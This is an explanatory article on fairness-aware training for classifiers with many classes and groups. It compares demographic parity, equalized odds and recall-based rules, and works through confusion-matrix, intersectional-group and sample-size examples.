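# Fairness-aware training with many classes and many sensitive groups in deep language and vision models

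## What fairness-aware training does, and why two classes and two groups were the starting point

Fairness-aware training is a family of methods for building machine-learning classifiers whose predictions or mistakes differ less between groups of people, such as women and men or members of different ethnicities. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a loan application "will repay" or "will default", or assign a scan to one of several diagnoses. Developers usually train a neural network on many examples with known answers, adjusting it until it makes few errors on average. The average can be low even when the error rate for some people is high, so fairness-aware training changes the procedure to take groups into account. Researchers developed most of the methods for two classes and two groups, but real tasks often have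 more of both.

Estimating age from a face photo is one such task. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, used UTKFace, a public set of 23,705 face images labeled with age and ethnicity. They divided age into three bands (25 and under, 26 to 45, over 45) and ethnicity into three groups (White, Black and everyone else). The age band is the class label, the answer the model must produce. Ethnicity is the sensitive attribute, a recorded trait that divides people into groups between which the model should not differ unfairly. People who share the same value of that trait form a group.

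With ordinary training, the rate at which the network predicted a given age band differed between groups by as much as 27.9 percentage points. Recall, the share of people truly in a band whom the network places there, differed by as much as 29.1 points. The fairness-aware method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose cut those gaps to 12.6 and 14.9 points, but it also lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, from 73.8 to 70.4. Methods in this field usually lose some accuracy when they narrow the gaps between groups.

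### Why ordinary training leaves gaps

For each photo, the last layer of the network produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for young, middle-aged and old become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, here young. During training, a loss measures how bad the prediction was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. Here it is about 0.41 if the person is young and about 2.41 if the person is old (over 45).

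Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, searches for the network weights $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers) that make the average loss over all $N$ training examples as small as possible. In the notation of Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its class label, and the quantity to minimise is

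$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, (x_i, y_i))$$

This formula has no term for group, but group size still affects the loss, because the overall average is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the data. In UTKFace, 42.5% of faces are White and 19.1% are Black. Cutting the average loss on White faces by 0.1 therefore lowers the overall average by 0.0425, while the same improvement on Black faces lowers it by 0.0191, less than half as much.

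Size is only part of the explanation. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIFair* that ordinary training fits the patterns in the data, including biased ones. In the UTKFace task, the true share of an age band differs between groups by up to 25.9 percentage points. A network that is unsure about a blurry face does better on average if it leans towards the ages common among faces of that ethnicity, so the gap in its predictions should resemble the gap in the labels. The gap in predictions is indeed similar, at 27.9 points.

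Hiding the sensitive attribute from the model, the obvious remedy, mostly fails. A photo has no separate field for ethnicity that could be removed. A table may have a column for sex, but a classifier trained without it can reconstruct it from the other columns. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that many features that each correlate slightly with sex can together predict it accurately.

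Most deep classifiers today start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a very large general collection of images or text. To fine-tune it, a team replaces the last layer with one that has an output for each of the team's classes, then continues training on its own examples. The team can update all the weights, or freeze the pretrained part and train only a small addition on top, which takes less compute. Neither method removes gaps between groups by itself. Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an image network to predict whether a person is at least 30. After ordinary training, the model's rates of predicting "at least 30" for women and men differed by 23.0 points. When they froze three other pretrained image networks and predicted youth in photos of celebrities, the gaps ranged from 21.4 to 23.5 points. Part of these gaps may reflect real age differences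 between the women and men in the photos, which raises the question of what a fair model should equalise.

### Three rules for two classes and two groups

The standard answers are easiest to understand for a yes-or-no decision. Here $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, and $A$ is the group, each either 0 or 1.

**Demographic parity** requires both groups to receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

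$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page for developers, gives the example of a university admissions model that accepts 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants, 20% of each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this equality between groups statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

**Equal opportunity** compares only people who deserve the positive outcome. It requires the recall for the positive class, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$, to be the same in both groups. Suppose that 20 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants are qualified, and that the 16 majority and 4 minority applicants the model accepted are all among them. The model has accepted 80% of the qualified majority applicants but only 40% of the qualified minority applicants, so it violates equal opportunity even though it satisfies demographic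 parity. Accepting 8 of the 10 qualified minority applicants would satisfy equal opportunity.

**Equalized odds** adds the same condition for people whose true class is negative. Suppose the model also accepts 6 of the 60 unqualified majority applicants and 1 of the 10 unqualified minority applicants. It then accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, so equalized odds holds. But it now accepts 27.5% of all majority applicants and 45% of all minority applicants, so demographic parity no longer holds.

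Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity to machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because they saw two problems with demographic parity. First, as Dwork and colleagues had pointed out, it lets a model choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill intent when there is little training data on one group. Second, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups truly differ in how often the outcome occurs.

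When two groups' true rates differ, making their predicted rates more similar than that puts an exact lower limit on their combined error. In a task with two classes, a group's predicted rate differs from its true rate by at most its error rate. So if the true rates of two groups differ by $\Delta\pi$ and their predicted rates by a smaller amount $\Delta DP$, their error rates must add up to at least $\Delta\pi - \Delta DP$. Shkabrii and colleagues use a set of celebrity photos in which the share labelled "attractive" differs between women and men by 40.0 percentage points. Their method reduces the difference in predicted rates from 52.8 points to 18.3. Any method that reaches 18.3 points on these photos must have error rates for women and men that add up to at least 21.7 points.

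A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, which is the criterion's main attraction. But the criterion assumes the labels are correct. If labels such as "attractive" or "qualified" reflect the labellers' prejudice, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that prejudice. Demographic parity makes more sense when the labels are suspect, and less when they record something real, such as age.

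### Data, training, outputs

A developer who has picked a rule can enforce it at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by relabelling examples or giving some more weight. In-processing changes the training, typically the loss. Post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, sorted 341 publications this way and counted 123 that worked on the data, 212 on training and 56 on outputs, with 70 using more than one. They covered only methods for tabular data, so the counts are weak evidence about methods for images and text.

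Hardt and colleagues adjust a model's outputs after training. Their procedure takes a score, such as an estimated probability of repaying a loan, and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group so that recall is equal across groups. It requires no retraining, but it does require knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made. An age classifier that receives only a photo doesn't have this information, and asking for it may be unwelcome or unlawful. Methods that act during training usually need group labels only for the training examples. The resulting model is attribute-blind, which is much of the reason to change the training despite the extra work.

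### How the field settled on binary tasks

The binary framing is older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to ask whether the tests used by schools and employers discriminated by race. The decision was usually whether to select someone. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined a fair test as one with equal true positive rates, a criterion now called equal opportunity, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds. The work then declined, in part because there was no clear way to choose between the competing definitions.

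When computer scientists took up the problem, a few convenient data sets shaped how they framed it. For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appeared 118 times, COMPAS 81, German Credit 35, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, 16.

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Income is continuous, and the people who prepared the data created the two classes by choosing that threshold. Fabris and colleagues note that both accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to where the threshold is set. In German Credit, the task is to predict whether a borrower in the 1970s paid every instalment on time. Many papers use it to study fairness between the sexes, although a coding error in the popular version makes it impossible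 to recover a borrower's sex.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. For a 2016 investigation, the news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS data set, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that the tool rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*). The developer answered that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. The dispute made COMPAS famous and made the conflict between definitions of fairness a central topic, but it considered only two outcomes and two races. The data set's reoffending label is also less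 reliable than the debate suggested, because it records re-arrest, which depends on where the police look.

The data had more than two racial categories, but researchers routinely discarded all but two. For example, *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) keeps only the 5,278 African American and Caucasian defendants and records race as a binary variable. Even Monnier and colleagues, who designed their method for many groups and many classes, still recoded race in the Adult dataset as White and Non-White.

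It was reasonable to start with two classes and two groups. Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds for any number of classes and groups, but concentrated on the binary case because they thought it contained the main conceptual and technical difficulties. That judgement has held up better for the conceptual difficulties than for the technical ones. Shkabrii and colleagues compared how many classes and groups seven earlier training methods could handle, and found that four work only with two of each. The other three had not been tested on more than two classes in their original papers.

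### What changes with a third class

With two classes, one prediction rate per group determines the other. If the model predicts "young" for 30% of a group, it predicts "not young" for the other 70%, so matching the "young" rate between groups also matches the "not young" rate. A developer can usually do this by moving a threshold on a single score.

With more than two classes, closing the gap between groups in one class can leave gaps in the others. Suppose a model sorts group A into young, middle-aged and old at rates of 30%, 45% and 25%, and group B at 50%, 35% and 15%. If the model closes the 20-point gap in "young" by moving a fifth of group B to middle-aged, group B's rates become 30%, 55% and 15%. The middle-aged gap is then as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the old gap is unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in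 Multi-Class Classification*, describe a binary rule as matching single numbers and a multiclass rule as imposing linked conditions on a whole set of probabilities that must sum to one.

The number of fairness conditions also grows with the number of classes and groups. With $K$ classes, each group has $K-1$ prediction rates that can vary freely, so demographic parity across $G$ groups requires $(K-1)(G-1)$ separate equations to hold. Equalized odds requires that many for each true class.

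| Classes | Groups | Equations for demographic parity | Equations for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 76 | 1,520 |

Each equation involves rates that the developer has to estimate from a finite number of people.

Grazioso and colleagues warn that splitting the problem into binary ones, such as "old" against everything else, lumps the remaining classes together and can hide differences between them. Suppose a model recognises 70% of people over 45 in both groups, but mistakes the rest for middle-aged in one group and for under 25 in the other. Comparing how often it recognises old people would not reveal this difference. This could not happen with two classes, because there is only one way to misclassify a member of each class. For that reason, as Jung and colleagues observe, equal recall across groups in every class is the same as equalized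 odds in the binary case.

Someone building the age classifier therefore faces decisions that researchers studying the binary case could skip. The developer must choose which of these many rates to equalise and which groups to compare, including combinations such as older Black women, and check whether the data contain enough people in each group. The developer then chooses a method: weighting examples by class and group, imposing explicit constraints on the gaps, or adding a penalty for them to the loss. How well each works depends on whether the model classifies images, classifies text or writes free text about a picture, so the developer needs evidence from models of the same kind. Finally, the developer has several trained models to compare, each with its own accuracy and gaps, as well as the option of training in the ordinary way and adjusting the outputs, which takes less compute.

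## Choosing what to equalise when there are many classes

With many classes, the fairness rules are easiest to compare through the confusion matrix. The entry in row $y$ and column $k$ is the share of people truly in class $y$ whom the model assigned to class $k$, so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal holds each class's recall. An audit needs one such matrix for each group, and the rules differ in which parts must match across groups.

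Zhang and colleagues write each rule as a limit on how far a group's rate may lie from the rate for everyone, with a tolerance $\xi$ that the developer sets. Under demographic parity, the limit applies to how often each group receives each predicted class, whatever the true class:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=k)| \le \xi$$

Classwise accuracy parity applies it to recall, the diagonal of the table:

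$$|P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=k, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=k)| \le \xi$$

Equalized odds applies it to every entry, so it covers each kind of mistake as well as the correct predictions:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y)| \le \xi$$

Demographic parity and classwise accuracy parity each need one constraint for every combination of class and group, while equalized odds needs one for every combination of true class, predicted class and group.

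| Rule | Limits for $K$ classes and $G$ groups | 3 classes, 4 groups | 28 classes, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $K \times G$ | 12 | 280 |
| Classwise accuracy parity | $K \times G$ | 12 | 280 |
| Equalized odds | $K \times K \times G$ | 36 | 7,840 |

Some of these limits follow from others, so the counts are higher than the numbers of independent equations given earlier. Removing the redundant limits barely helps, because exact equalized odds with 28 classes and 10 groups still requires 6,804 equations. There would also be little data for each rate. Even if 100,000 test examples were spread evenly, each combination of true class and group would have only about 357 examples for estimating 28 prediction rates.

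Each group is compared with the overall rate, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points allows two groups to differ from each other by up to 10.

### One number from many gaps

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 people from groups A, B and C into three classes, such as the three age bands. Each table cell gives the number of correct predictions, with the recall in brackets.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
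|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 of 150 (0.80) | 270 of 300 (0.90) | 120 of 150 (0.80) |
| Group B | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 129 of 150 (0.86) | 35 of 50 (0.70) |
| Group C | 35 of 50 (0.70) | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Recall gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The model classifies 820 people correctly, an accuracy of 82%. The recall gap in a class is the difference between the highest and lowest group recall. A developer can summarise the three gaps by their average, called the classwise accuracy gap, which is 0.20, or by the largest gap, which is 0.30.

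The choice of measure can reverse which of two models looks fairer. Suppose the developer retrains, and the new model gets 39, 26 and 9 members of group C right in the three classes instead of 35, 21 and 10, with no change for groups A and B. The gaps become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.35. The new model is much fairer by the mean gap, which falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but less fair by the worst gap, which rises from 0.30 to 0.35. That rise comes from one more error among the 20 members of group C in class 3, which could easily be chance.

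Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, recommend reporting both the worst gap and the mean gap. The worst gap exposes a large problem confined to one class, and the mean shows how the model does across all classes. Reporting both matters more as the number of classes grows. With 28 classes, a gap of 0.56 in one class and none in the others averages out to 0.02, while a team could close 27 of 28 gaps without changing the worst one. Grazioso and colleagues use only the worst gap, justifying this with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a system should be judged by how it treats the worst off.

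Both figures depend only on the best-served and worst-served group in each class. In class 3, group B's recall could fall from 0.70 to 0.50, misclassifying ten more people, and the gap would stay at 0.30. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, make this objection to a related measure, the ratio of the lowest recall to the highest. They also report the Gini coefficient of the groups' recalls, which economists use to measure income inequality and which takes every group into account.

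### What equal recall leaves out

Groups with equal recall can still get different wrong labels, as the earlier example of people over 45 showed, and in some tasks the difference is dangerous. Suppose a hospital system sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "not urgent", and correctly labels 80% of urgent patients in each of two groups. It labels the other 20% "soon" in one group, so they wait a few hours, and "not urgent" in the other, so they go home. Classwise accuracy parity can still hold exactly, but equalized odds fails by 20 percentage points, because the share of urgent patients labelled "not urgent" is 0% in one group and 20% in the other.

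Grazioso and colleagues therefore split equalized odds into two parts. They call equal recall in every class "diagonal equality", and equal rates for every specific mistake "off-diagonal equality". The second condition implies the first because each row of a confusion matrix adds up to 1. If every kind of mistake is equally common in two groups, correct predictions must be equally common too.

Many papers use the name "equalized odds" for equal recall alone. Jung, Lee and colleagues do so, as do Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) in *FairGrad*, a method that reweights examples during training. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), on compressing training sets, reports the worst and mean recall gaps as "equalized odds" gaps. Zhang and colleagues call equal recall "equal opportunity". Jung and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on classwise robust optimization, call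 it "equalized conditional accuracy" and present it as the natural extension of equal opportunity. Anyone comparing published results has to check the formula, since the triage system above would score a perfect 0 under some definitions of equalized odds and 0.20 under others.

Many methods settle on recall for a technical reason. Maheshwari and Perrot's method works with any fairness rule that can be written as a weighted sum of the error rates in each cell. Recall is one minus a cell's error rate, so it fits for any number of classes. Their version of demographic parity covers only two classes. With two classes, everyone misclassified from one class is assigned to the other, so the error rates determine how often each class is predicted. With three, an error rate of 20% doesn't determine which of the two wrong classes the model assigned to those people.

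### Testing each class against the rest

Testing each class against the rest, the binary shortcut that Grazioso and colleagues warn about, can make a serious gap look small. Suppose each group in the hospital has 100 urgent patients and 400 "soon" patients, and the system labels 10% of the "soon" patients "not urgent" in both groups. The binary test for "not urgent" lumps urgent and "soon" patients together. If the system wrongly labels 40 of 500 patients "not urgent" in one group and 60 of 500 in the other, the test shows a gap of 4 points. Among urgent patients, however, the system makes this error for none of the 100 in the first group and 20 of the 100 in the second, a gap of 20 points.

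According to Grazioso and colleagues, demographic parity, equalized odds and equal overall accuracy carry over from two classes to many without this shortcut. So does conditional demographic parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having similar credit scores. Equal opportunity and predictive equality do not, because they single out a positive and a negative class respectively, and a task with three triage levels has no single class of either kind. Predictive parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group. Grazioso and colleagues extend this requirement to predictions of every class, which makes it stricter than the original even when there are only two classes.

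To measure the distortion, Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on two tabular data sets. One was the Adult census data, with people sorted into three classes by income and education. The other recorded whether university students dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. They computed the worst gap across all classes, then compared it with the gap from each class-against-the-rest test of the same predictions. These are the results for women and men in the Adult data:

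| Comparison | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, less education, against the rest | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Low income, more education, against the rest | 0.323 | 0.334 |
| High income against the rest | 0.274 | 0.178 |
| All three classes together | 0.323 | 0.334 |

An auditor who tested only the first class would report a demographic parity gap of 5 points, when the worst gap is 32 points. In Grazioso and colleagues' main results, binary tests understated gaps by up to about 0.40 and sometimes overstated them. One overstatement came from a separate binary model trained to recognise students who were still enrolled. Its accuracy gap between groups defined by gender and international status was 0.404, compared with 0.243 for the three-class model.

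An auditor can avoid much of the problem by running a binary test for each class and keeping the worst result. In the table, this would have missed nothing, because the largest figure in each column equals the figure for all the classes together. This always holds for demographic parity, because the rate of predicting one class is the same whether or not the other classes are merged. For equalized odds it depends on the data. When Grazioso and colleagues compared male and female students, the largest binary gap was 0.117 and the three-class gap was 0.149. Between international and other students, the gaps were 0.263 and 0.416. Pooled mistakes explain some of that difference, but probably not all. The three-class figure is an average of the worst gap in each of ten test splits, and international students make up only 2.5% of the data, so chance alone would make the worst gap in each split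 large.

This also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but doesn't specify a measure. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a provider could formally meet that duty with a binary test, even when the system chooses among many outcomes.

### Which rules can hold together

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when groups differ in their true classes, but the conflict is less absolute with three classes than with two. Under equalized odds, the model treats members of a given true class alike whatever their group, so a group's rate of receiving class $k$ depends only on its mix of true classes:

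$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=a) = \sum_{y} P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y)\, P(Y=y \mid A=a)$$

For demographic parity to hold as well, the differences between the groups' class mixes must cancel out in this sum for every class. With two classes, that happens only if the predictions are independent of the true class. With three, Grazioso and colleagues prove that it can also happen when the classes the model fails to separate are exactly those whose shares differ between the groups. Suppose the true classes split 50/30/20 in one group and 30/50/20 in another, and a model recognises class 3 perfectly but puts everyone else in class 1. The model then predicts the three classes at rates of 80%, 0% and 20% in both groups, and both rules hold.

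They consider this very unlikely in practice, and the example with groups A, B and C shows why. The true classes split 25/50/25 in group A, 33/50/17 in group B and 50/30/20 in group C. A useful three-class model can cancel only one pattern of difference between groups, such as a shift between classes 1 and 2 with class 3 fixed. These groups differ in more than one such pattern, so no model that learned anything about the true classes could satisfy both rules.

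Demographic parity and equal recall are much easier to combine, because equal recall doesn't constrain which wrong classes the model predicts. The table shows how a model classifies two groups of 100 people each, X and Y, with X's count before the slash and Y's after it.

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 / 28 | 9 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 45 / 35 |
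| 2 | 3 / 9 | 28 / 36 | 4 / 0 | 35 / 45 |
| 3 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 16 / 16 | 20 / 20 |
| Total | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 100 / 100 |

Recall is 80% for every class in both groups, and the model assigns 40%, 40% and 20% of each group to classes 1, 2 and 3, although the groups' true classes differ. It reaches these equal rates by making different errors in each group. Of group X's class 1 members, it puts 20% in class 2 and none in class 3, while for group Y the figures are 9% and 11%. If class 3 is the worst outcome, the members of group Y have good reason to object, but comparing recall and assignment rates would not reveal the difference.

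Equalized odds also conflicts with sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of belonging to each true class, whatever their group. Suppose a triage system labels 80% of urgent patients and 10% of all others "urgent" in both groups, and that 30% of patients in one group are truly urgent but only 10% in the other. Out of 100 patients from the first group, the system labels 31 urgent and is right about 24 of them, or 77%. Out of 100 from the second, it labels 17 urgent and is right about 8, or 47%. Grazioso and colleagues prove that, with any number of classes, the two rules can't both hold if the true classes occur at different rates in each group and the model sometimes gives the same label to members of every true class. A perfect model satisfies both rules. But when the rates differ, even a perfect model can't satisfy both sufficiency and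 demographic parity.

### Matching the rule to the task

Since the rules conflict, the developer has to decide which differences matter for the task. Demographic parity suits tasks that distribute a benefit, as well as those with suspect labels. If a bank offers three tiers of credit, for example, the rule prevents one group from being concentrated in the lowest tier. It is a poor fit for diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in one sex, and equal rates of diagnosis would mean missing cases in one sex or diagnosing healthy people in the other.

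Equalized odds fits tasks with trustworthy labels in which some mistakes do more harm than others, such as triage and credit. Grazioso and colleagues describe a credit model that wrongly rejects 15% of middle-tier applicants in one group and 45% in another. Classwise accuracy parity is a reasonable substitute when the classes have no order and one mistake is about as bad as another, or when there is too little data to estimate the rate of every kind of mistake. Sufficiency matters most to someone who must act on the output, such as a doctor who needs "urgent" to mean the same thing for every patient.

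Equalising overall accuracy is the weakest choice, because groups with equal accuracy can have different kinds of errors. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a triage system that classifies 85% of patients correctly in every group, but whose mistakes are all routine cases marked urgent in one group and all emergencies marked routine in another.

A developer doesn't have to equalise everything a rule covers. Maheshwari and Perrot define a version of equal opportunity that applies only to a chosen set of desirable classes. If a hospital needs equal recall only for urgent patients, four groups require 4 limits instead of 12. Also limiting how often the system labels urgent patients "not urgent", the error that made the first triage example dangerous, brings the total to 8, compared with 36 for full equalized odds.

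### Measures that count accuracy

These fairness figures can't be interpreted without accuracy, because a model that puts everyone in class 2 meets demographic parity, classwise accuracy parity and equalized odds exactly. In every group, it assigns class 2 to 100% of people, and its recall is 1 for class 2 and 0 for the other classes. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to guarantee that their search for the most accurate fair classifier always has a solution. For groups A, B and C, such a model would classify 48% of people correctly instead of 82%.

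Less extreme versions are harder to spot. Suppose a model stops predicting class 3 and its other correct predictions stay the same. The gap in that class drops from 0.30 to 0 because recall is now 0 for every group. The mean gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the worst from 0.30 to 0.20, while accuracy falls from 82% to 65.5%. This is levelling down, because groups A and B lose all their correct predictions in class 3 and group C gains nothing.

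Dentcheva and Tian propose a way of combining the groups and classes that avoids this. They borrow from finance, where a risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Within each class, they start from the average loss and add a charge for every group whose loss is above that average. With error rates standing in for the losses, the risk of class $y$ is

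$$W_y = \bar{e}_y + \kappa \sum_{a} w_{a,y} \max(0,\; e_{a,y} - \bar{e}_y)$$

where $e_{a,y}$ is the error rate of group $a$ in class $y$, $w_{a,y}$ is the group's share of the class, $\bar{e}_y$ is the class's average error rate, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the charge. They then combine the classes in the same way, by adding a charge for each class whose risk is above the average.

In class 3, the error rates are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the average is 0.25. Group B exceeds the average by 0.05 and makes up 23% of the class. Group C exceeds it by 0.25 and makes up 9%. The charges add up to 0.034, so with $\kappa = 1$ the risk is 0.284. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 between groups and 0.5 between classes, as Dentcheva and Tian do, gives these results for the three models:

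| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Worst gap | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.213 |
| Retrained, better for group C in classes 1 and 2 | 82.8% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.200 |
| Everyone in class 2 | 48.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.645 |

The model that puts everyone in class 2 has the smallest gaps and by far the worst risk. However, the risk weights each group by its size, so group C's very poor recall in class 3 adds only 0.023 to the risk of that class. This keeps a few people from having too much influence on the result, but it also means that doing better on a small group lowers the risk very little.

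Dentcheva and Tian tested their approach only on linear models and two-class tasks, and their training algorithm relies on a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. They trained models on data from 20,000 Californians to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them in eight states on ten groups defined by sex and race. Their method raised the ratio of the lowest group recall to the highest from 0.56, for a standard linear classifier, to 0.67, with almost no change in F1 score. A method that constrained the groups' recalls directly did worse than the standard classifier, at 0.53.

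## Deciding which groups to compare and whether the data can support them

The examples so far put each person in a single group (A, B or C), but real people have a sex, an ethnicity and an age. A developer can compare groups on one attribute at a time, or compare combinations such as Black women over 60. Comparing combinations reveals serious gaps that separate comparisons can miss, but it soon splits the data into groups so small that a measured gap may be due only to chance.

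### Gaps that appear only at intersections

Suppose a developer tests the age classifier on 400 people over 45, with 100 in each combination of sex and ethnicity, and counts how many it classifies as over 45.

| Recall | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both ethnicities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An intersectional group is a set of people who share a combination of values of sensitive attributes, such as Black women. Separate audits by sex and by ethnicity can find no gap even when a model misses 40% of positive cases among older Black women and only 10% among older Black men. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018, and researchers have since observed it in models that read chest X-rays.

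Real cases are less symmetrical than the table, but the effect can be large. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial image classifiers across gender and skin tone. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gaps for combinations of the two were bigger than the gender gap and the skin-tone gap added together.

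Checking combinations of attributes also covers each attribute separately. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo prove in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* that if every intersectional group stays within a given distance of the overall rate, every broader group does too. For recall, this is because the figure for women is a weighted average of the figures for Black women, White women and so on, so it can't be further from the overall rate than the furthest of them. The reverse doesn't hold, as the table shows.

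The difficulty is the number of groups. If a data set records $M$ attributes with two values each, there are $2M$ groups that share one value and $2^M$ that share a value for every attribute. Counting partial combinations as well, such as "Black women of any age", gives $3^M$ groups, because each attribute can take either value or be left open. (That total includes the group with everything left open, which is everyone.)

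| Two-valued attributes | One attribute at a time | Full combinations | Full and partial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Each group then splits again by true class. With 28 classes, 100,000 evenly spread examples give about 357 people per class and group if there are 10 groups, but only about 112 if there are 32, and real data are never spread evenly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*. The Communities data set they use describes 1,994 US communities by 18 two-valued attributes, covering ethnic make-up, incomes and language. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, 1,180 occur, and 1,175 of those each contain at most 1% of the data, or 19 communities.

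### Telling a gap from chance

The example with groups A, B and C is small enough to work through by hand. The largest gaps were between A and C, the smallest group. If the developer drew another 20 people from group C in class 3, the model might well recognise 8 or 12 of them instead of 10. The standard error measures how much a gap would typically vary from one such sample to another. For recalls $r_A$ and $r_C$, estimated from $n_A$ and $n_C$ people, it is

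$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A} + \frac{r_C(1-r_C)}{n_C}}$$

| Class | Recall, group A | Recall, group C | Gap | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (150 people) | 0.70 (50 people) | 0.10 | 0.073 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.90 (300 people) | 0.70 (30 people) | 0.20 | 0.085 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.80 (150 people) | 0.50 (20 people) | 0.30 | 0.116 | 2.6 |

The small group supplies nearly all of the uncertainty. In class 3, group C accounts for 92% of the squared standard error.

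The gaps in classes 2 and 3 exceed 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that chance alone would cross in about 5% of samples if the model served both groups equally well. But the developer made nine comparisons (three pairs of groups in each of three classes) and picked out the largest. If no real gaps existed, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. The usual correction divides the 5% by nine, which raises the threshold to 2.77 standard errors, and none of the gaps passes it.

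That is not evidence that the model treats the groups alike. After the same correction, the plausible range for the class 3 gap runs from −0.02 to 0.62, which includes both no gap and a very large one.

Averaging over the three classes gives stronger evidence of a gap. Group C's recall is on average 0.20 lower than group A's, with a standard error of only 0.054 because the errors in the three class estimates partly cancel. The average gap is therefore 3.7 standard errors, well past the usual significance thresholds. So the developer has good reason to think the model serves group C worse, but much weaker reason to think the problem is concentrated in class 3. The data therefore don't support training that targets the class 3 gap specifically.

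If the true recalls are the ones in the table, the developer needs about 43 members of group C in class 3, instead of 20, for an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, and about 76 in class 2, instead of 30. In class 1, adding people from group C alone would not be enough, because the uncertainty about group A's recall is already too large to detect a gap of 0.10 reliably. The developer would have to test more of group A as well.

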